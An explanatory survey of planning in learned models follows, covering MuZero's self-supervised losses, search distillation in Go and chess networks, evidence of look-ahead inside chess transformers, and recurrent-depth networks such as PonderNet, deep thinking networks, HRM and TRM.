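If MuZero's model leaves out too much, extra training on what the world looks like should help it in unfamiliar surroundings. Anand, Walker and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), using Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Their agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen levels.

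Some versions of MuZero added a *self-supervised* loss, whose targets come from the observations instead of the rewards. The reconstruction loss trains the network to redraw the screen, the contrastive loss trains it to tell the real future from unrelated frames, and the self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own encoding of later frames. The table gives the average score on new levels, where 1 is the maximum.

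| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a model but never plans with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

Training a model without using it to plan accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14-point gain from Q-learning to MuZero. This fits He and colleagues' suggestion that the model is valuable largely as a representation. The self-supervised losses then added another 0.14 points.

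Anand and colleagues also fitted a decoder to the plain MuZero without letting it influence what the network learned. In the maze game Chaser, the hidden state held the exact current position of the player's character but had lost it five steps ahead. The version with reconstruction kept track of it. A value-equivalent model may leave out only what has no effect on reward, and the character's position clearly affects it. In games this varied, rewards alone seem too weak a signal for the model to learn even what affects them.

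With only ten training levels, self-supervision barely improved play on new ones. It also did little for new tasks on Meta-World, a set of jobs for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at unseen tasks without reconstruction and 25.0% with it. After training on 45 tasks, the success rates were 17.7% without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. In this test the agent has no chance to find out what the new task rewards, and a better representation of the arm and the table does not provide that information.

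### Chance events

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts one next state even when the real outcome depends on chance. Oh and colleagues had conjectured that such models could be good enough, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved it for a single step. Under certain continuity conditions, there is always a deterministic model that predicts the correct expected value, as the state worth 5 did above. Searching further ahead is harder because, from a single averaged state, the search has to plan the same reply for both outcomes.

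A model that draws its next state at random could represent both, but MuZero's loss trains such a model badly. Suppose again that the real outcome is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A correct random model also produces each value half the time. Its draw differs from the real outcome by 10 in half of all cases, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 5 has an error of 25, so training will favour it. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss *uncalibrated* if it can be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one. They correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting the variance of the predicted values, which leaves both models with an error of 25.

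The correction fixes how the model is trained, but not how the value function is trained. MuZero's loss also pulls the values of the two outcomes towards each other, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning values with a standard loss. On small random decision problems, their corrected loss usually gave the most accurate values, except where the problem was almost deterministic. The corrected loss clearly improved a MuZero-style agent that controlled simulated humanoids, but made less difference with simulated dogs. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic.

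### Which errors matter

Two studies from 2026 examined how far a model can depart from reality before planning suffers. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) used an 8×8 grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that describe a state matter for this task, and the other six are distractions. Wang and colleagues added noise to an otherwise perfect model. Two of the noisy models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded in 97% of attempts when the noise affected only the distractions and in 37% when it affected mainly the numbers that mattered.

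The first kind of noise was harmless by design, because the planner ignored the distractions. The more informative result is that total error was a poor guide to success. Across 55 models, its rank correlation with success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for the error on relevant numbers alone. Which numbers were relevant also depended on the task. When a previously decorative colour was used to mark which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. A detail that a value-equivalent model can safely omit for one task may therefore be essential for another.

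In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) went further and trained a model without trying to match future states. The model learns from recorded behaviour to predict only how far the agent is from a goal, which can be any later state in the recording. By the usual measure, its imagined states were orders of magnitude less accurate than those of a model trained to predict states. Yet a planner using it reached its goals in 63.2% of attempts, averaged over 17 datasets, compared with 32.9% for the strongest non-hierarchical alternative. The planner performed worse when a state-prediction loss was added to the model's training.

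This seems to contradict the Procgen results, where such losses helped. The number of goals may explain the difference. A Procgen game has a single scoring rule, whereas Hu and Xu's model has to give the right distance to many different goals. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, each goal adds another value function, which leaves the model less room to omit something important.

Hu and Xu also restricted which plans the planner could consider. It varies the random input to a policy that has learned to stay close to the recorded behaviour, rather than varying the actions directly, so most of the plans it considers resemble something in the data. In MuZero, a similar restriction comes from a prior that AlphaZero had used to speed up its search.

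## Training a network to imitate search, then removing the search

MuZero trains its policy network to give higher probability to the moves that its search favoured. After enough training, the network should be able to find many of those moves in a single pass, without searching. Researchers can test this by switching off the search and letting the policy network play alone. The drop in strength shows how much of the benefit of searching the network has not learned.

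### The training loop

Two teams developed this kind of training independently. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named it Expert Iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a network that learns from it. Each round has four steps:

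1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. The apprentice trains to reproduce those shares.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next search by suggesting moves. In a later version, it also estimates who is winning.

The network steers the next search away from poor moves. In Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without the network. Doubling the simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56%.

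Anthony and colleagues also trained an apprentice on the expert's final choices alone. It predicted the expert's moves about as well as an apprentice trained on the shares, but played about 50 Elo points worse. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 75% of games.) The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so a network trained on them can concentrate on the decisions where a mistake matters more.

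Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move and a value v. During training, MCTS ran 1,600 simulations before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The policy target π(a) came from the simulation counts, as in MuZero, and the value target z was 1 if the player went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training reduced this loss:

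l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The three terms correspond to MuZero's value loss, policy loss and penalty on large weights, and θ stands for all the weights. The network started with random weights and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### Why the search makes a good target

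The loop depends on the search having better move probabilities than the network that guides it. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed why it usually does. They proved that the shares of simulations in AlphaZero's search approximate the solution of an optimisation problem:

π̄ = the y that maximises Σₐ q(a) y(a) − λ KL(p, y)

Here y is any set of move probabilities, q(a) is the search's estimate of the value of move a, and p is the network's prior. KL(p, y) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / y(a) ) measures how far y is from the prior, and is zero when they are equal. The search therefore favours moves with high values, subject to a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty's weight is λ = c√N / (k + N), where k is the number of available moves and N is the number of simulations, so the prior matters less as the search gets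 longer.

The solution is π̄(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)), with the number α chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two moves. The search values left at 0.5 and right at 0.7, but the prior strongly favours left. With c = 1.25 and the values held fixed, the target changes as follows:

| | Left | Right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Target after 50 simulations | 51% | 49% | 0.60 |
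| Target after 800 simulations | 17% | 83% | 0.67 |

The target's expected value can't be lower than the prior's. Choosing y = p carries no penalty and scores exactly the prior's expected value, so the best y must score at least that much after its penalty. Training towards the target is therefore a *policy improvement*, provided the search's value estimates are right. If they are wrong, the network learns the search's mistakes.

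The actual shares match this solution only roughly when there are few simulations. A good move the search discovers late has little time to accumulate tries, and a move it never tries can't gain any share. Grill and colleagues replaced the shares with the exact solution and got better results than the original AlphaZero algorithm, especially with few simulations.

### How much the network keeps

In their first experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate an ordinary MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After learning from about 400,000 positions, the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against that MCTS. A single pass through the network was as good as 10,000 simulations, although the search it imitated was fairly weak and judged positions by random play.

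AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to imitate a much stronger search and fell far short of it. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while its raw network, playing without search, was rated 3,055. That gap of 2,130 points implies that the raw network should win fewer than one in 100,000 games against the full program. Still, the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015.

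The raw network cannot easily catch up with the search because any improvement in the network also improves the search. Anthony and colleagues saw this in Hex, where later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training, but by then the experts had improved too.

Chess shows a similar gap. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, and also tested the players on 10,000 puzzles. A player with only a value network must choose its move by comparing the positions its legal moves lead to.

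| Player | AlphaZero: rating | Puzzles solved | Leela: rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value network alone | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Removing the search lowered AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo points and Leela's by 566. Choosing moves with the value network instead of the policy network recovered part of the loss, so even comparing positions one move ahead improves play.

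More training can make up for less search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and tested saved copies on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Using ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed per move by a factor of about 15, at equal playing strength. On logarithmic scales, this trade-off is a straight line with a slope of about −1.2. For example, an agent that needed 450 units of computation per move would need only 30 after ten times the training, and 2 after a hundred times.

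The exchange continued down to a tree with a single node, which leaves no lookahead. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for this. The best agents were on par with a program that plays perfectly, and a network with two layers of 512 units was enough to reach that level. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was still more than 2,000 points behind the version with search after 40 days, so replacing the search on a full Go board would take far more training, if it is possible at all.

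A trained network can use what it has learned in every later game, while a search has to start again at each move. Jones, however, had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, because a search has to solve only the current position and training has to prepare for every position.

### A chess network trained on Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network on the results of a search that does not change as the network improves. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that combines a programmed search with a small, fast evaluation network. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute.

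The student was a *transformer*, the kind of network used in language models, in which each part of the input can draw information directly from any other part. The largest version had 270 million weights in 16 layers. Given a position and a move, it predicted Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, it ran once for each legal option and picked the one with the highest prediction, without computing any of the positions that could follow.

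This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero did with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it could not have memorised the answers. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish setting used to train it. Its ratings against humans and programs are hard to compare because they come from different pools of players. But a chess master who studied the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than humans do.

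The network also had trouble finishing won games. The training data gave every forced mate found by Stockfish a 100% chance of winning, whether it took two moves or ten. When several moves had the maximum score, the network could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and eventually draw. A search would find the line that ends in mate. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by consulting Stockfish when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, so the version that played on Lichess still used some search.

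The network also received only the current position, so it could not tell whether that position had occurred before. A game is drawn when the same position occurs three times. The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately cause such a draw, but the network could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

### Newer chess networks

*Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), improves on this design by giving each of the 64 squares its own place in the transformer and letting the network adjust which squares it connects according to the position. Leela's developers trained such a network on the moves and results of games that Leela played against itself with search. The design raised Leela's rating with search by more than 100 Elo points. Without search, the network is rated 2,374.

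Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that imitation is not the best way to prepare such a network to play without search. Leela's search needs a prior that covers several promising moves because it checks them before choosing, whereas a player without search has to commit to the top move. The training games also come from a player that searches, so they contain few of the positions the weaker raw network gets into.

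The network played against itself without search and learned from the results, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had considered promising. After 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. Its playing strength improved by at most about 17 rating points, and some of that is probably luck, since this was the best of many configurations. Another version, trained directly on puzzles, got better at finding forced wins and solved 96.8% of the puzzles, but it became a much worse player overall, losing about 260 rating points.

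Adding a search can still help a network that plays well without one, but it slows the network down. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that ChessLFM, a network with 231 million weights, gained about 310 rating points from a search three moves deep, which made each move take about 30 times as long. Even so, its rating of 2,001 was well below the 2,403 of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, which has 9 million weights and does not search.

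*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. Its network, DiffuSearch, generates future play as part of choosing a move, without a separate search program. DiffuSearch resembles the built-in planners that unroll a model, because its designers chose to make it predict the future.

### Taking the search out of MuZero

MuZero uses search for three things: producing the policy targets, choosing moves in the training games (which determines the situations the network learns from), and choosing moves at test time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these contributions in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pac-Man with changing mazes, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and control of three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They ran each version ten times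 per task. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

| Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Full search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| One-step lookahead | Search | Network | 66.7% |
| Full search | Search | Network | 90.3% |
| Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

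Most of the benefit of search came during training, and the network kept it after the search was removed. Better targets and better training games helped about equally and worked best together. Searching at test time made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go, and helped only slightly even in Sokoban.

The training searches did not need to be deep either. With trees limited to two moves, the raw network still did reasonably well on every task, including Sokoban and Go. In every task except Go, the search only had to compare the moves at the root carefully, and below the root it could follow the network's own policy without balancing exploration. The number of simulations mattered more. Too few gave poor targets, but in many tasks too many also made the network worse.

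Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents much more search than they had used in training. At 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the training budget, which ranged from 10 to 50 simulations across tasks. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised it only about 2 points above the training-budget score, so the learned model was not the only weakness.

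Breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of favouring those the network recommends, caused scores to collapse even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, five steps were enough to compare all the actions at the root, yet the agent did much worse than the policy network alone. The value network had learned mostly from moves the agent would make, so it misjudged the results of other moves. Jinke He and colleagues later found the same weakness in MuZero's learned model.

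The last test measured *zero-shot generalisation*, the ability to handle new situations without further training. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes played in new ones, some from a different maze generator. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt performance beyond that. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the agents still scored far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

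Search helped D-TSN far more when Mittal and Lee closed one exit of its hall than it helped MuZero in unfamiliar mazes. But D-TSN had learned its model and values specifically for use in its search, and the rest of the hall was unchanged. MuZero's value network and policy prior had to evaluate unfamiliar mazes, and a search that relies on both can't easily correct their errors.

### What the raw network contains

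A raw network might simply recognise good moves from patterns on the board. It might also carry out a compressed search in its layers, working through a few future moves before it answers. Forced mates provide one way to look for such a limit, because a player has to see further ahead to find a longer one. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often Leela's raw network played every move of a mate correctly:

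| Length of the mate | 1 move | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole line correct | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| First move correct (rough estimate) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

Longer lines give the network more chances to make a mistake, so the second row divides each rate by the rate for mates one move shorter. This gives the rate for the first move alone, assuming that the positions after it resemble those in the shorter test. The first move still becomes harder to find as the mate gets longer. This would happen if the network looked only a few moves ahead, but also if it recognised patterns, since there are fewer signs of a distant mate on the board.

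Other behaviour points more towards pattern recognition. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' largest network fell from grandmaster level to nearer amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The pieces still move as usual, so a program that worked out the consequences of moves should lose less strength, though it would still lose some if it judged the resulting positions by familiar patterns.

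Studies of the internals of Leela's networks have found some look-ahead. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported that one network represents optimal future moves in addition to the next move. Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up by Sandmann and colleagues, in which a smaller network's middle layers often found the winning move, but its last layers replaced it with a safer one. Changing the activations there restored most of these wins. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the network behind the 2,374 rating evaluates candidate moves at the same time, along largely separate pathways. In one position, it gave a higher probability to a pawn capture (35.8%) than to an immediate checkmate (28.8%), apparently because it overrated a defence. No such study has shown a network building a search tree, returning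 to an earlier position and trying another line.

The evidence therefore suggests that Leela's network both recognises patterns and computes something about later moves. It evaluates several candidates in parallel instead of visiting positions one after another as MCTS does. It is fair to call this look-ahead, but there is not yet enough evidence to call it search.

Even if researchers find a search inside a network trained this way, it will not be a clean example of a network learning to plan on its own. The training data includes the move probabilities that a search produced but none of its steps, such as the replies it examined or the lines it abandoned. Gradient descent would have had to produce those steps. But it would have been fitting answers that a program had already computed by looking ahead, and one way to fit them is to compute something similar.

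XLVIN's executor copied the steps of value iteration, and MCTSnet had a built-in search tree, so both had even more help. The DRC learned from rewards alone, so its route-building is much better evidence that a network can learn to search without an existing search to copy.

A direct comparison would require training one chess network on Leela's search results and an identical network on game results alone, then examining both for representations of future moves. Miłosz and colleagues' network cannot serve as the second network, because it learned from Leela's search before it began to play for itself.

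## Recurrent-depth networks: repetition is supplied, the algorithm is learned

Leela's raw network passes each position through its layers once, whereas a recurrent-depth network applies the same block of layers many times. Its designers build in the repetition, but it has to learn a useful step to repeat. Most of the networks in this section learn from finished answers, such as mazes with the correct route marked. These answers don't include the steps that lead to them, so any algorithm a network follows is one it learned during training.

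### Learning when to stop

A standard recurrent network makes one update for each item of its input, however hard the item is. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the number of updates vary. After update n, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number hₙ between 0 and 1. The network adds these numbers up and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99. Its answer is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps:

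y = Σ pₙ yₙ, where pₙ = hₙ for n < N, and p_N = R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_N₋₁)

The remainder R makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the halting unit produces 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, so the network stops after three updates. R is 0.6, so the three outputs have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

With no limit on time, the network would tend to run for as long as possible. Training therefore adds a *ponder cost* of N + R to the usual loss L:

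total loss = L + τ (N + R)

The ponder cost in the example is 3.6, and the time penalty τ sets its weight. Gradient descent works through R, which changes smoothly, because N changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient. Raising h₁ or h₂ lowers R, and once their sum reaches 0.99, the network stops after the second update.

The choice of penalty matters because networks can learn to exploit it. When Graves penalised the expected number of steps instead, the networks gave the first step a high probability of halting, which kept the expected number low. They then continued to a later step and made its output large enough to still dominate the average.

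Graves tested the method, known as ACT, on parity. The input was a list of 64 numbers, some 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the network had to decide whether the number of ones was odd. With a single update, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. But the results depended heavily on the penalty, and Graves had no principled way to choose it.

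Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treated halting as a matter of chance. In their design, λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then:

pₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

If λ is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at the first three steps, the network stops there with probabilities 0.1, 0.27 and 0.504, which leaves 0.126 for later steps. When it stops, it gives its current answer instead of an average. The loss is:

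loss = Σ pₙ ℓₙ + β KL(p, g)

Here ℓₙ is the error of the answer at step n. The second term pulls the stopping probabilities towards a preset pattern g, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. This pattern replaces ACT's penalty on each step. The network can depart from it: with a pattern that averaged ten steps, PonderNet learned to use about three for the parity task.

In a harder version, the networks were trained on lists with up to 48 non-zero numbers and tested on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet's average number of steps also rose from about three to five, although it was given no information about which lists were harder. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) applied ACT to convolutional networks that solve mazes, also to match computation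 to difficulty.

Jensen and colleagues' agent also learned when to take more time, but it used that time for rollouts whose form the researchers had fixed. A halting unit controls how many times a step runs without specifying what the step computes.

### One block, many times

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) asks whether a network trained on small problems can solve larger ones by repeating the same layers more times. Its "deep thinking" network turns a picture of a maze into a grid of features, passes the grid repeatedly through a block of four convolutional layers, and then marks each pixel as on or off the route. Convolutions work on pictures of any size, so the same network can run on a larger maze.

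The training mazes measured 9×9 pixels but only 5×5 cells, because walls also take up pixels. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13-pixel mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

Depth alone does not explain the result, because a recurrent network with 44 layers solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, while a network of the same depth with separate weights in every block solved 22.5%. The difference was greater on *prefix sums*, where the network reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with extra iterations solved over 90% of longer strings. Networks with separate weights and up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings.

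The extra iterations helped only up to a point. In one example, the network had the correct route for two iterations and then changed a few pixels. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this problem *overthinking* in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They found that accuracy could collapse completely if the network ran too long, and they made two changes to prevent this.

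- **Recall.** The network receives the original picture again at every iteration. Small errors can build up in the features, but they can no longer erase the problem.
- **Progressive loss.** In training, the network first runs for a random number of iterations without learning from them. It then runs for another random number, and training adjusts the weights to bring the result closer to the solution. The two numbers add up to at most 30.

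The random start keeps the network from learning behaviour specific to one iteration, such as the fifth, because the network receives no reliable signal of which iteration it is on. It has to learn a step that makes progress from whatever state the previous one produced. The full loss mixes this term with the ordinary error after 30 iterations.

The table shows how networks that trained on 9×9 mazes and 32-bit strings did on much larger problems.

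| Network | 59×59 mazes | 512-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and progressive loss | 97% | 97% |
| Recall only | 83% | About the same, after twice as many iterations |
| Progressive loss only | Failed | A handful solved |
| Neither | Failed | 0% |

The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues show a solved maze of 801×801 pixels, which took 20,000 iterations, the equivalent of about 100,000 layers. On chess puzzles, the two changes improved accuracy by only about 4%.

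Lee and colleagues found that giving GPPN the map again at every step (recall) made little difference. But they ran GPPN for about as many steps as in training, and recall matters most when a network runs for far more steps than in training.

Training the network to reach solutions quickly did not work as a substitute for the progressive loss. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues penalized errors more heavily at later iterations. The resulting network solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

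The researchers also interfered with networks that had already solved a maze. When they replaced all the features with zeros after 50 iterations, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in features from a different maze, the network returned to the solution for the maze in its input image. When they moved the exit two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its route within a few iterations. The DRC, by contrast, sometimes kept to its old route when Bush and colleagues opened a shorter one.

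### Dead-end filling

All of these training mazes are trees, meaning they have no loops and only one route connects any two cells. A network can therefore solve them without comparing routes. One simple method is *dead-end filling*, which *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses as a reference procedure. A cell with only one opening can't be on the route unless it is the start or the goal, so the method walls it up. This may turn the next cell into a dead end, so the method repeats until none remain.

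Suppose the route runs from the start S through A and B to the goal G. A side passage leads from A to C and then to D, and another leads from B to E.

| Round | Dead ends filled | Cells still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | S, A, B, G, C, D, E |
| 1 | D, E | S, A, B, G, C |
| 2 | C | S, A, B, G |

In every round, the same rule updates every cell based on its immediate neighbours, which is the kind of step a repeated convolution can learn. A larger maze with longer side passages needs more rounds of the same rule.

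Now suppose we open a passage between D and E. There are then two ways from A to B, one direct and one through C, D and E. Every cell on this loop has at least two openings, so the method fills nothing and leaves both ways marked.

Several researchers have recognised this method in trained networks. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR AI trained Bansal and colleagues' network on small mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 one. Negative values appeared at the dead ends and spread along the side passages. They spread past a junction only after all but one of its branches had filled. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes a similar network that seems to discard, at each step, every cell with one remaining neighbour.

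Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the idea on 143,000 mazes. They compared the output of Bansal and colleagues' trained network, which they call DT-Net, with that of dead-end filling. The two matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including many with loops, where both gave the same wrong answer. These shared mistakes are stronger evidence than the shared correct answers, because any good method would solve the mazes without loops.

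However, another test counts against the idea that DT-Net learned dead-end filling. In the original training mazes, the start was always a dead end. Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several openings, which makes no difference to dead-end filling. DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and extra iterations did not help. Failures became more common as the number of openings increased, but otherwise followed no clear pattern.

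DT-Net therefore behaves very much like dead-end filling on mazes that start the way its training mazes did, but differs from it on other mazes. Knutson and colleagues say it "approximately learns" the method, and they cite work from 2023 suggesting that its intermediate steps also match those of dead-end filling. Neither they nor the FAR AI researcher edited the spreading values to see whether the route would change, as Bush and colleagues did with the DRC.

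When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with a few loops, overall accuracy rose sharply, even when only 1% of the possible extra passages were open. But these networks extended less well to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer resembled any algorithm the researchers could identify. Knutson and colleagues wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. If so, the lack of loops in the original mazes may have helped by allowing a very simple rule to fit perfectly.

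A common explanation for why these networks can run so long, and one that Bansal and colleagues believed, is that they settle into a *fixed point*, a state that further iterations no longer change. Knutson and colleagues tested this and found that DT-Net usually ends up alternating between two internal states. It did this on at least 88 of 100 mazes at every size from 19×19 to 59×59, and still solved all of them. Another network, PI-Net, always settled into a fixed point but made mistakes on large mazes. A program that waited for DT-Net's state to stop changing before reading the answer could therefore wait forever, even though the answer was correct.

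### Two networks that revise their answers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) repeats two blocks at different speeds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a low-level module that updates at every step and a high-level module that updates once every T steps:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once every T steps

Both modules are small transformers, x is the puzzle, and the network's answer is read from z_H. In the main experiments, one run consists of two cycles, each with two low-level updates and one high-level update. An outer loop repeats this run up to 16 times and keeps the state between runs. Training measures the error after every run but doesn't pass the error signal back to earlier ones. The network therefore learns to improve whatever state a run starts from, much as a deep thinking network does under the progressive loss. A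 halting output can end the loop early.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that most of this structure is unnecessary. On her account, z_H is simply the current answer and z_L is the working that leads to it. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps an answer y and some working z, and updates both with a single network of only two layers:

1. Update z six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous z.
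2. Update y once, using y and z.
3. Do this three times in all, and pass the error signal back only through the last.
4. Repeat the whole procedure up to 16 times, as in HRM.

A puzzle can therefore pass through the two layers 336 times, which amounts to 672 layers.

Both networks learned from 1,000 examples, plus altered copies for some tasks. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles are so hard that a good conventional solver takes back 22 guesses on average. Maze-Hard has 30×30 mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps.

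| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without repetition | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million for Sudoku, 19 million for mazes | 87.4% | 0.0% |

HRM's well-known "nearly perfect" Sudoku results came from training on a much larger set of 3.8 million puzzles. A transformer without repetition solved 16.9% after training on the same set.

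Repetition is not enough if the repeated step doesn't suit the problem. The TRM without attention learns a fixed set of weights for combining the positions on the board. This works for the 81 squares of a Sudoku but fails completely on the 900 squares of a maze.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one feature of the Sudoku network at a time. With four layers and half as many updates of z, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, although the total depth was slightly greater. With fewer updates in each run, accuracy fell to 73.7%. More repetition also lowered accuracy in one run, to 84.2% with 72 layers instead of 42. She suspects that small, repeated networks do well because they overfit less, but says she has no theory to explain it. VIN similarly learned more from the same data when its sweeps shared weights than when they did not.

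The largest drop, to 56.5%, came from copying HRM's training method. To save memory, HRM sends the error signal back through only the last update of each module. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the state has already reached a fixed point, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's state was still changing when it used the shortcut.

#### Where HRM's score comes from

HRM also attracted attention for scoring 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few examples show how to transform a coloured grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured 32% on a hidden set of tasks. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, which revises the answer, mattered far more. One revision added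 13 points, and using eight loops instead of one doubled the score.

ARC Prize then varied the number of loops in training and testing separately. A network trained with up to 16 loops but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one loop. Adding more loops at test time made less difference. Hamrick and colleagues found much the same for MuZero, whose search was most useful during training. In both cases, the extra computation helped largely by training the network to give a better first answer.

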